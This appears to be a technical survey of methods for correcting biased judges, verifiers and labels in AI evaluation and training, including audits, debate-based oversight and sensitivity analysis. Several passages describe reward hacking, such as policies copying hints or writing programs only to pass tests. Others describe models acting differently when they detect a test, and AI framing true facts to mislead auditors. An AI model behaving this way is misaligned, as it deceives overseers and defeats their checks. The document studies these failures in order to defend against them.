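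Human labels have the same problem, because every correction estimates the average trusted label, whatever that label measures. If engineers give the wrong verdict on 10% of programs at random, an assistant that is right 90% of the time would get a trusted pass rate of 82%, and collecting more labels would not fix the error.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a sense of how large such errors can be. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI systems fix real problems in open-source software, and automatic tests determine whether they succeeded. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes their projects accept, review 296 of the AI-written changes from three projects. The maintainers did not know which changes came from an AI.

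The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI systems' approval rates by 0.68, so that an approval rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the success rate based on maintainers' reviews was still 24 percentage points lower than the rate based on the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others failed to fix the problem or broke something else.

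METR's adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen formula with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. It assumes that maintainers never approve a bad change, and that they reject good changes from AI systems as often as good changes from people. If they approved 10% of bad changes, an approval rate of 34% would mean a true rate of 41% instead of 50%. The sensitivity estimate is based on 47 changes, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted figure anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

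The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A developer who measured the gap on scikit-learn and subtracted it from the test results for pytest would overestimate maintainers' approval by 25 points. The newest system in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and none of the systems could respond to reviewers' comments, so the figures don't show what current systems can do. The study is still strong evidence that passing tests and satisfying maintainers are different things.

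Automatic tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that this may happen when tests are written to check one particular change. METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked, but those problems were not a random sample.

Hiding the author from the reviewer helps keep trusted labels accurate as well as fair. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers close changes because they oppose AI-written code, or explain only that a change looks AI-written. Developers who used ordinary acceptance decisions as trusted labels would count these closures as failures of the code. Even METR's reviewers may have guessed the author from the style.

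Developers can measure random disagreement by having two engineers check the same programs independently. This won't reveal a mistake that both engineers make, or settle whether they should be judging correctness, style or maintainability. Someone has to decide what the label means before more labels are worth buying.

Corrections can also fail if a model detects signs of a test and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use, because error rates measured in the test may not apply there. Random samples from real use are a safer source of trusted labels. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats monitoring during use as part of oversight, alongside audits before release.

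## Using audits to correct training

Correcting a training signal, unlike correcting a measurement, changes the assistant. This can also change the judge's error rates, because training favours the mistakes the judge misses. For example, if the judge always passes programs written only to satisfy the tests, training will make such programs more common. A pass rate corrected with the old error rates can then rise even if the assistant is right no more often than before.

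An audit obtains trusted labels for selected outputs of a system in training or use. To correct training, audits have to be repeated as the policy changes.

### How accepted errors spread

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each answer. An accepted error is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Let p_G be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer and p_H the probability of an accepted error. The verifier never rejects a correct answer in their model, so the acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then p_G = p(1 − q), and

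change in p_G = (1 − q) · (change in p) − p · (change in q)

for a small step of training. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever the second term is larger than the first. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 70% and q rises from 30% to 45%, correct answers fall from 42% to 38.5%.

To find when q grows, Moya and colleagues compare three groups of answers: correct (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of its log probability, which is the direction of parameter change that makes the group more likely fastest. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

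(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. The second is never negative. It arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward in proportion to their share, so they can reinforce their own growth.

In the simplest policy, with one program in each group and a separate parameter for each program, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q. The share of errors therefore grows when they outnumber correct answers. Starting with 20% correct answers and 30% accepted errors, the training equations give:

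| Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 84% | 28% | 56% |
| 95% | 26% | 69% |
| 99% | 19% | 80% |

Correctness improves at first and then declines, while the reward rises throughout. If the two starting percentages were swapped, the same training would eliminate the errors. Real policies don't follow such a simple majority rule, because they share parameters between answers. In one of the paper's simulations, changing only the features of the rejected answers was enough to make correctness fall early, fall late or keep rising.

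### The limits of the training record

Even a complete record of training, with every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter and gradient, can be the same whether all the accepted programs are correct or some are wrong. If training starts with the same policy and the same random choices in both cases, it draws the same prompts, produces the same programs, receives the same verdicts and makes the same updates. An alarm that uses only the record must therefore sound in both cases or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

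Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong is not enough to correct training. Moya and colleagues take one possible division of the accepted answers into correct and wrong, then swap the two groups. The record is the same in both cases, so any guess about whether a particular answer is correct will be right in one case and wrong in the other. An update that makes errors rarer in the first case makes correct answers rarer in the second. No method based on the record alone can therefore guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. This includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which limits how far the policy moves but doesn't prevent it from moving towards errors.

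The proofs show that no guarantee can hold in every possible world, but a particular monitor may still work well. For example, a developer who knows that a correct program never overwrites the test files can rule out many of these worlds. This knowledge, like an audit, comes from outside the verifier.

### Projected audit correction

Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate p, which is the direction of ordinary training, and let h be the gradient of p_H. Developers can use audits to estimate h. For each accepted error auditors find, developers take the direction that would make that answer more likely and divide it by the answer's chance of being audited. They then add up the results and divide by the number of answers generated.

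Moving against h makes accepted errors rarer, but it can also make correct answers rarer, because the answers share parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of h that lies along g:

h⊥ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g.

Training then follows g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction has no component along g, so it leaves the current growth of acceptance unchanged. Any probability that it takes from accepted errors must therefore go to correct answers. For the policy at the start of the table above, with λ = 3, the speeds of change are:

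| Update | Correct answers | Accepted errors | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward alone | +0.032 | +0.063 | +0.095 |
| With −λh, no projection | +0.054 | −0.148 | −0.094 |
| With −λh⊥ | +0.117 | −0.022 | +0.095 |

Accepted errors become rarer only if λ‖h⊥‖² is greater than g·h, which here requires λ to be above 2.2. If the correction stays strong enough throughout training, the share of errors at time t satisfies

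q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + D/(4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)).

D is an upper bound on how strongly the verifier's reward pushes the policy towards errors, and κ is a lower bound on ‖h⊥‖²/p_H. With D = 1 and λκ = 5, the bound on q approaches 5%. The theorem assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every accepted error the policy might make. It also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, though real test suites sometimes do.

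Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and at least one mistake in the earlier pairs, so copying the hint earned full reward. The table gives averages over five runs of 20 training rounds.

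| Training | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward alone | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The audits made a large difference, even when each run used 72 instead of 293. The projection mattered less. With full auditing, it raised correctness sooner (85% after five rounds, compared with 66% without it), but the correction without it ended about as well. The test was favourable because the model had already seen correct solutions in earlier training, the hint offered one obvious way to cheat, and the audits were always right.

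### Partial and mistaken audits

Randomly auditing a few answers still gives the right correction on average, because each audited error is weighted to represent the ones that nobody checked. This holds only for answers that have some chance of being audited. The correction is also noisy. If developers audit 1% of accepted answers and each update uses 16 of them, 85% of updates include no audited answers, and any error found counts a hundredfold. Auditing a fixed subset can also work, provided that training against the audited errors makes the others less likely too. In simulations with a neural policy, accepted errors remained common when the subset was small and nearly disappeared when it was larger.

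Moya and colleagues say little about mistaken audits, but their equations show what random mistakes would do. Suppose auditors pass a share a of accepted errors and fail a share b of correct answers. The gradient of p_G is g − h, so the audits on average give

(1 − a)h + b(g − h) = (1 − a − b)h + bg.

The projection removes the last term and leaves (1 − a − b)h⊥. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the correction keeps 70% of its strength. In the example above, λ = 3 then has the effect of λ = 2.1, just below the required 2.2, and accepted errors slowly grow. Developers can compensate with a larger λ. Without the projection, the bg term would also hold back acceptance. This is a reason to prefer the projected version, but an experiment with perfect audits could not test this advantage.

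Systematic mistakes by auditors are more dangerous. If auditors always miss errors in confidently written programs, the correction treats the faulty programs as correct. It moves probability from the errors auditors recognise to the other accepted answers, so it can make such errors more common.

### Human and AI labels in one loss

Preference training allows a similar correction. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine many AI labels with a smaller number of human ones. Their first method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), applies the idea behind prediction-powered inference to the training loss. Let ℓ be the usual loss for a pair of answers. The corrected loss is

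(average ℓ with AI labels, over the AI-labelled pairs) − (average of w · [ℓ with AI label − ℓ with human label], over the human-labelled pairs).

The second part estimates how much the AI's mistakes distort the loss. The weight w is needed when one model wrote the AI-labelled answers and another wrote the human-labelled ones. It is the pair's probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second. These weights can become extreme for long answers. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% per token, the ratio is about 52 for a 200-token answer and about 2,750 for a pair of such answers.

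Xia and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most of the order of

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights),

multiplied by a factor that grows as the penalty for leaving the starting policy weakens. N and n are the numbers of AI and human labels, v measures the flexibility of the policy, and ν is the rate at which the AI and human labels disagree. In the middle term, a judge that disagrees with people 10% of the time makes each human label count as ten. The proof requires the weights to stay within fixed limits. When the two labels for a pair disagree, the correction also rewards an ever wider gap without limit, so DDPO shares robust DPO's risk of overconfidence on memorised pairs.

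In the main experiments, the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In another test, a small language model supplied the cheap labels and a larger one stood in for the human labelers. Win rates are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | DDPO | Ordinary DPO with all labels true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
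| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed between 77% and 92% of the gap when the errors were random flips, but only 60% when they came from a real judge. The result with the real judge is the better guide to systematic error. Xia and colleagues did not compare DDPO with training on the human labels alone, so the results don't show how much the AI labels added.

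DDPO's weights adjust for the models that produced the training data, but not for changes in the policy during training. The second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), generates new answers during training and reweights the human-labelled pairs to match the current policy. Its main bias term depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the judge, so that term is small if either error is small. But the guarantee for the trained policy assumes that both errors shrink to zero, so it does not cover a judge with a lasting bias. As the policy changes, fewer of the labelled answers resemble its current output. Clipping the largest weights keeps training stable but brings back some of the bias. On film reviews, DIPO raised the win rate from 79.9% to 87.4%, though an existing method without the correction reached 86.8%.

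### Choosing which outputs to check

Developers who can't check everything may want to look where errors are most likely. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for conflicts between the reward model and the policy before training. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers. An answer's conflict score is

| (reward − average reward) / SD of rewards − (log probability − average log probability) / SD of log probabilities |,

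with averages and standard deviations (SD) taken over the answers to that prompt. An answer with a reward two standard deviations above average and a log probability one below scores 3. The method also compares the two rankings of the answers. It sends prompts with poor agreement and high average conflict to people, retrains the reward model on their labels, and then trains the policy.

Liu and colleagues used another reward model or GPT-4o in place of people. On a helpfulness task, the trained policy's average score from a stronger reward model was −2.3 without new labels, 1.0 with new labels for randomly chosen answers, and 3.4 with new labels for the same number of answers chosen by conflict. On a safety task, where lower scores are safer, the corresponding scores were 3.9, −0.6 and −2.9. Stricter thresholds selected fewer answers and gave safer policies. Smaller random samples also gave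 safer policies, so choosing answers by conflict can't explain the whole trend.

The method assumes that agreement between the policy and the reward model is safe because the starting policy is strong. If both favour the same faulty program, there is no conflict to find. Training on the reward also makes the policy agree with the reward model, whether or not the reward is right, so conflict becomes a weaker warning in later rounds. Developers could find shared errors by also checking a random sample of low-conflict answers.

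### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how to divide a labelling budget between cheap labels and correct ones. They trained Llama-3 8B on yes/no language tasks, first with cheap labels from a much smaller model and then with correct labels. A correct label cost a notional $1 and a cheap one $0.10. The table shows the best mix at each budget, averaged over three datasets.

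| Budget | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Cheap labels are right often enough to improve the model. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, the next dollar is better spent on a correct label. With a budget of $257, the best mix spent roughly half on each kind. Using the correct labels where the model was least certain raised accuracy at that budget to 79%. Larger models needed fewer examples, which favours spending on correct labels. But these were classification tasks with fixed test sets, and no policy was learning to exploit the cheap labels' mistakes. Those mistakes would probably do more harm in reinforcement learning.

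In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study a related choice between two kinds of human check when estimating a statistical quantity. Two AI models each guess an answer, and a person can either say which guess is closer or, at a higher price, find the true answer. For each item, the method sets the probability of each kind of check to make the final estimate as precise as possible. Comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. Some true answers are always necessary, because without them the estimate does not approach the right value however much data there is.

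*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to the initial data barely improved its reward model, whereas adding carefully selected pairs improved it steadily. Its human annotations cost between $0.10 and $0.70 a pair. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends more effort per comparison when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons when an AI judge makes them cheap. The exact split of a budget may not matter much. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) found that a wide range of splits between example answers and reinforcement learning came within 2% to 10% of the best. The range carried over from small models to large ones, so developers can look for it on small models.

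*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) gives a method for combining expert and AI labels while keeping the number of labelling errors small. The method assumes that the dataset is fixed and the experts are right, so its guarantee doesn't extend to new answers from a policy trained on those labels.

### When no person can judge the output

An audit, as Moya and colleagues define it, reveals whether an answer is correct. For some outputs, no engineer could tell, even with unlimited access and a week to work. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One common reply to this problem is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of a logical formula. Finding values that make the formula true may be very hard, but anyone can check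 values that an AI proposes.

Other claims do not come with such evidence. In an example from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), an AI reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. A person can check a reported violation by reading the pages the AI cites, but no single page shows that a law was not broken. In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a second AI argues the opposite case. If it claims to have found a violation, the person needs to check only that claim. This works if the second AI is able and motivated to find what the first one missed.

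The evidence for debate is encouraging but limited. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found that judges are more accurate when they hear two opposing AIs than when they question a single AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time. The paper's own method uses a single AI but accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance of passing a false claim. As with a panel of judges, several checks add much less protection if they tend to miss the same false claims.

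*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also develops checks for a single AI, but they require a description of the computation the AI is supposed to perform. The paper leaves open the case where people don't know how to do the task at all. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* raises the further difficulty that an AI's advantage may come from having learned facts that people don't know. A person may then be unable to check even the evidence.

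Another reply is to divide the work into parts that people can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that success on the training task must then reliably indicate success on the real one, both during training and after deployment. According to the paper, this is unproven for research tasks without clear standards of success. Correct functions can still make a bad program if they are based on a misunderstanding of what the client needs.

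Developers could also use another AI to check a model's answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that, on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended trivia questions, stronger checkers did better. No checker of either kind can reveal an error that both models make. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how reliable each annotator is likely to be. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy, but the adjustment depends on knowing where annotators are unreliable.

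An AI can influence an auditor in unwanted ways even when the auditor's verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes that an AI can lead a person to the right answer with accurate statements while choosing which other facts to mention and how to frame them. For example, an auditor might correctly conclude that a program works but be left with a misleading impression of its risks.

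Practice lags behind these proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, and no known published work on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

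## Sensitivity analysis and bounds

Developers who cannot get trusted labels and have no instrument can still ask how large a hidden error would have to be to change a decision. In a sensitivity analysis, they assume a size for the error (the sensitivity parameter), work out what the data would then imply, and repeat this for other sizes.

Suppose an AI judge passes 60% of an assistant's programs, and the developers know that it passes 90% of correct ones. They don't know its specificity, the share of wrong programs that it fails. If they are confident that the specificity is between 0.6 and 0.8, the Rogan–Gladen correction puts the share of correct programs between 40% and 57%. If the developers need at least 45% of programs to be correct, their decision depends on whether the specificity is above about 0.645, which may be easier to argue about than its exact value.

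Comparisons between systems depend on a different assumption, that the judge's error rates are the same for each system. Suppose the judge passes 66% of a second assistant's programs. If the assumption holds, the second assistant is better than the first at any specificity in the range. If the judge fails 70% of the first assistant's wrong programs, the second is still better as long as the judge fails more than 58% of the second's wrong programs.

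### How strong a confounder would have to be

Suppose developers regress ratings on features of the answers and find that raters prefer answers that cite sources. A hidden variable could produce this result. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* points out that experts tend to ask about niche topics, which leads to complex answers, and that they also tend to prefer such answers. If complex answers contain more citations, unrecorded expertise could make citations look more popular than they are.

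The usual formula for omitted-variable bias needs two slopes that involve the hidden variable, and developers would struggle to guess slopes for something nobody has measured. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrite the bias in terms of two shares between 0 and 1:

|bias| = √(R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × SE × √df.

R²_D is the share of the variation in citing that the hidden variable explains after accounting for the recorded features. R²_Y is the same share for the ratings, after accounting for both the recorded features and citing. SE is the standard error of the estimated effect, and df is the number of ratings minus the number of fitted coefficients.

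Suppose citing a source appears to add 0.30 points to a rating, with a standard error of 0.05 and df of 2,000. If the confounding exaggerates the effect, the corrected estimates are:

| Hidden variable explains this share of ratings | And this share of citing | Corrected effect of citing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.19 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | −0.03 |

The 12.5% in the third row is the robustness value, the strength at which a confounder equally related to citing and ratings would remove the whole effect. With f = |t| / √df, where t is the estimate divided by its standard error, it equals

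RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes that a confounder that explains less than 12.5% of the variation in either citing or ratings can remove the effect only if it explains more than 12.5% of the variation in the other. A confounder that explained all the remaining variation in ratings would need to explain only 1.8% of the variation in citing to remove the effect.

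Collecting 100 times as many ratings would raise t from 6 to 60 but leave f and the robustness value unchanged. A developer with a large dataset can therefore have a precise estimate that a modest confounder would overturn. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett add in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for these calculations, that the same formula covers several confounders acting together, even non-linearly.

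The formula applies to linear regression. For preference comparisons, developers could regress which answer won on the differences between the two answers' features, which gives effects on the win rate. A high robustness value doesn't show that citations are worth having, because raters may reward them without opening them.

### Benchmarks from recorded variables

Whether a confounder of 12.5% is plausible depends on what determines citing and ratings. Researchers often use a recorded variable as a benchmark. Suppose that, of the variation the other recorded features leave unexplained, answer length explains 8% for citing and 10% for ratings. Putting these figures directly into the formula reduces the estimated effect of citing from 0.30 to 0.09.

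Cinelli and Hazlett show that this shortcut can understate the bias. Omitting the hidden variable also distorts the apparent strength of length, even if the two are unrelated, because both are connected with citing. Under their benchmark, which corrects for this distortion, a hidden variable as strong as length could reduce the effect to 0.05, and one twice as strong could reverse it to −0.23.

The benchmark is informative only if people know enough to say that no hidden variable is stronger than length. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages were more favourable towards peace. The attackers targeted women for sexual violence but had almost no other information about individuals. A researcher could therefore argue that, within a village, no hidden variable predicts injury as well as gender. Developers may be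 able to make a similar argument about citations if they know, for example, that the assistant cites sources mainly when its search tool is on.

Researchers can define "as strong as" in several ways, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that each definition gives a different robustness check. The cutoff for calling a result robust is also a matter of judgement. In *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022), results based on people's behaviour held up well, but whether questionnaire results counted as robust depended much more on the reader's cutoff.

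### Limited confounding and Manski's bounds

Another approach limits how much a hidden variable can change the chance of receiving something. Suppose an assistant adds an explanation to half of its programs. Users accept 80% of the programs with an explanation and 60% of those without, so explanations appear to raise acceptance by 20 percentage points. Let e(x) be the chance of an explanation given the recorded information x, and e(x, u) the chance given the hidden variable u as well. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, assumes that the odds based on these two chances differ by at most a factor of Λ:

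1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

If Λ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Λ = 2 and the recorded chance is 50%, the true chance can be anywhere from 33% to 67%. For the assistant, the possible effects are:

| Λ | Effect of explanations on acceptance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 8 to 33 |
| 2 | 0 to 40 |
| 3 | −13 to 47 |
| No limit | −40 to 60 |

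At Λ = 2, explanations might have no effect. Suppose some users accept every program and the rest accept none. The data would look the same if the users who reject everything made up 20% of those who received an explanation and 40% of those who did not, a difference of a factor of 2.

The last row gives the economist Charles Manski's worst-case bounds, which make no assumption about confounding. Nobody knows how the users who received an explanation would have reacted without one, or how the others would have reacted with one. The lower bound uses the least favourable values for these missing reactions, and the upper bound uses the most favourable. For a yes/no outcome, the range between them is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero. It can rule out very large effects, but without further assumptions it can never show that explanations help.

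In the table, the range widens steadily from the original estimate to Manski's bounds, but other sensitivity parameters behave differently. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (Jun and Zincenko, 2026) instead varies the number of hidden types of people, and applies the method to data on a job training programme. A standard one-type model gave an effect of about 0.07 on the paper's measure of earnings. With two hidden types, the effect was either 0.28 or 0.56, and with three or more the data gave only a version of Manski's bounds. Jun and Zincenko prefer this parameter because people can discuss whether a population has two types or four, whereas a limit on odds is harder to interpret. Their method relies on an assumed shape for the outcomes within each type.

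### Policies that hold up under confounding

When the effect of a change is known only within a range, the decision also depends on the developer's criterion. In the example with Λ = 3, acceptance would be at least 60% if every program had an explanation and at least 40% if none did. A developer who wants the highest guaranteed acceptance would therefore add explanations to every program. But adding them could also lower acceptance by 13 points, so a developer whose default is no explanations, and who would change it only for a guaranteed improvement, would keep the default.

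In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) give methods for both aims under the marginal sensitivity model. They derive formulas for the worst case and search for the rule, based on recorded characteristics, that makes it as good as possible. In data on a US job training programme, the usual method, which assumes no hidden confounding, assigned nearly everyone to training. As they allowed for more confounding, their method became more selective, favouring people with more education but lower past earnings. In data on Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children, the usual method assigned nobody to the programme, while their method prioritised children from families with lower incomes and less educated mothers.

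The Head Start result shows that preparing for the worst doesn't always mean doing less, because the outcomes of children left out of a programme are also uncertain. But it doesn't establish that the robust rule was better, since nobody knows how the children would have fared under each rule.

A bound looser than the assumptions require can make a policy too cautious, as Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*. They derive the tightest possible bound for any number of alternative actions and a more precise way to estimate it.

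Jin and colleagues choose Λ by leaving out each recorded variable in turn and seeing how much the estimated odds change. In the job training data, eligibility was randomly assigned, which provided an instrument, so they could also check Λ against the range the instrument implied. Developers without an instrument can use only the leave-one-out method.

### Correlation with the true reward

In AI training, the sensitivity parameter can be the correlation between a proxy and the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

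One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Under ordinary driving, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys. But a policy trained to maximise it blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so motorway traffic moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, based on total commuting time, fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. When training included a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the true reward rose to −1,150.

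The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation. Rescale the proxy P and the true reward so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The true reward is then rP + √(1 − r²) W, where W is the part unrelated to P. Suppose a new policy raises the average of P by m. Nobody has measured W, but its average can fall only as far as the change in the policy's behaviour allows, which gives

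change in true reward ≥ r m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy has moved from the base policy. It is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² over outputs sampled from the base policy.

The formula also applies when developers keep the highest-scoring of several programs. The table gives the gains, in standard deviations of true value, when scores follow a bell curve. The second column shows the gain if the errors also follow a bell curve.

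| Programs to choose from | Gain with bell-curve errors, r = 0.7 | Guaranteed change, r = 0.4 | Guaranteed change, r = 0.7 | Guaranteed change, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | −5.0 | −2.9 | −0.6 |

In the worst case, especially bad programs get the highest scores but are so rare in the base policy's output that they barely affect the correlation. So even a correlation of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring of 100 programs is better than an ordinary one.

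### Training against the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to maximise the right-hand side of this inequality. This is equivalent to maximising the true reward when an opponent picks the least favourable true reward with the given correlation. They compare this max–min method with Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method on five simulated tasks. In the chatbot task, a large reward model serves as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations from the starting policy's average.

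| Task | True reward, starting policy | True reward, earlier method | True reward, max–min | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
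| Chatbot | 16.0 | 16.5 | 16.3 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max–min method had a better worst case than the earlier method on every task, and all its policies earned more true reward than the starting policy. It earned less true reward than the earlier method on three of the five tasks, but that comparison favours the earlier method because its developers had used the true reward to tune it.

However, every worst-case figure in the table is negative. The starting policy's worst case is zero, because the calculation fixes its average reward at zero. The starting policy is therefore safer than any of the trained policies by the method's own standard, so training did not find the best solution to the max–min problem. The figures also leave out situations that the starting policy never reached, where the true reward has no lower limit.

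Extra knowledge about the true reward gives a better guarantee. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. The worst case rose to 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When they evaluated the same policies with the true reward's features, some of which were missing from training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

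### Choosing the assumed correlation

The results depend heavily on r, the assumed correlation. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case performance. This procedure doesn't use the true reward and produced policies that beat the starting policy, but it doesn't measure the actual correlation. In the traffic task, only the policies trained with r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 beat the starting policy, while in the pandemic task, only those trained with r = 0.7 or more did.

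Liu and colleagues suggest that developers who don't know r start with a moderate value, since 0.3 to 0.4 worked well in the traffic and tomato tasks. But in the pandemic task, those values gave true rewards of about −19, compared with −12 for the starting policy. They also did worse than the starting policy in the insulin task.

Developers could estimate r from trusted labels. With 100 labels and an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.79. But this estimate is for the policy that wrote the labelled programs, and the correlation can fall during training without any new kind of error. Suppose scores and true value follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.71, and the policy learns to write only programs that would have scored in the top tenth of the original policy's programs. Among these programs, the correlation is 0.38. The inequality allows for this drop because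 it compares the new policy with the original one. Developers who start a second round of training from the new policy would have to measure r again.

### A test with a known answer

Sensitivity analyses are hard to check because the true effect is usually unknown. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) uses a case where it was known. Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random group of computers, while other users could choose to switch it on themselves. Researchers can therefore compare the true effect, measured using the random group, with what they would have estimated from the volunteers without an experiment.

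For a general measure of the computers' performance, Young and Dillon's adjusted estimate from the volunteers matched the experiment. Its robustness value was only 1.3%, and a hidden variable comparable to total computer use, the strongest recorded variable, could have pushed the estimate past zero. For the outcome the feature was meant to change, the volunteers' data showed a fall of 54 percentage points, but the true fall was 43. The robustness value for this estimate was about 75%, so the biased estimate looked far more robust than the correct one.

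The robustness value measures how much confounding it would take to reduce an effect to zero. The effect on general performance was correct but tiny, so a small confounder could have cancelled it. The effect on the targeted outcome was large enough that even a serious bias would not eliminate it.

Benchmarking did not reveal the size of the bias either. The recorded variables hardly predicted the targeted outcome, so none of them was a useful guide to the strength of a missing one. Young and Dillon used the strength of computer use in the analysis of general performance as a benchmark. A hidden variable that strong would have changed the estimate by about one percentage point, but the actual error was about eleven points.

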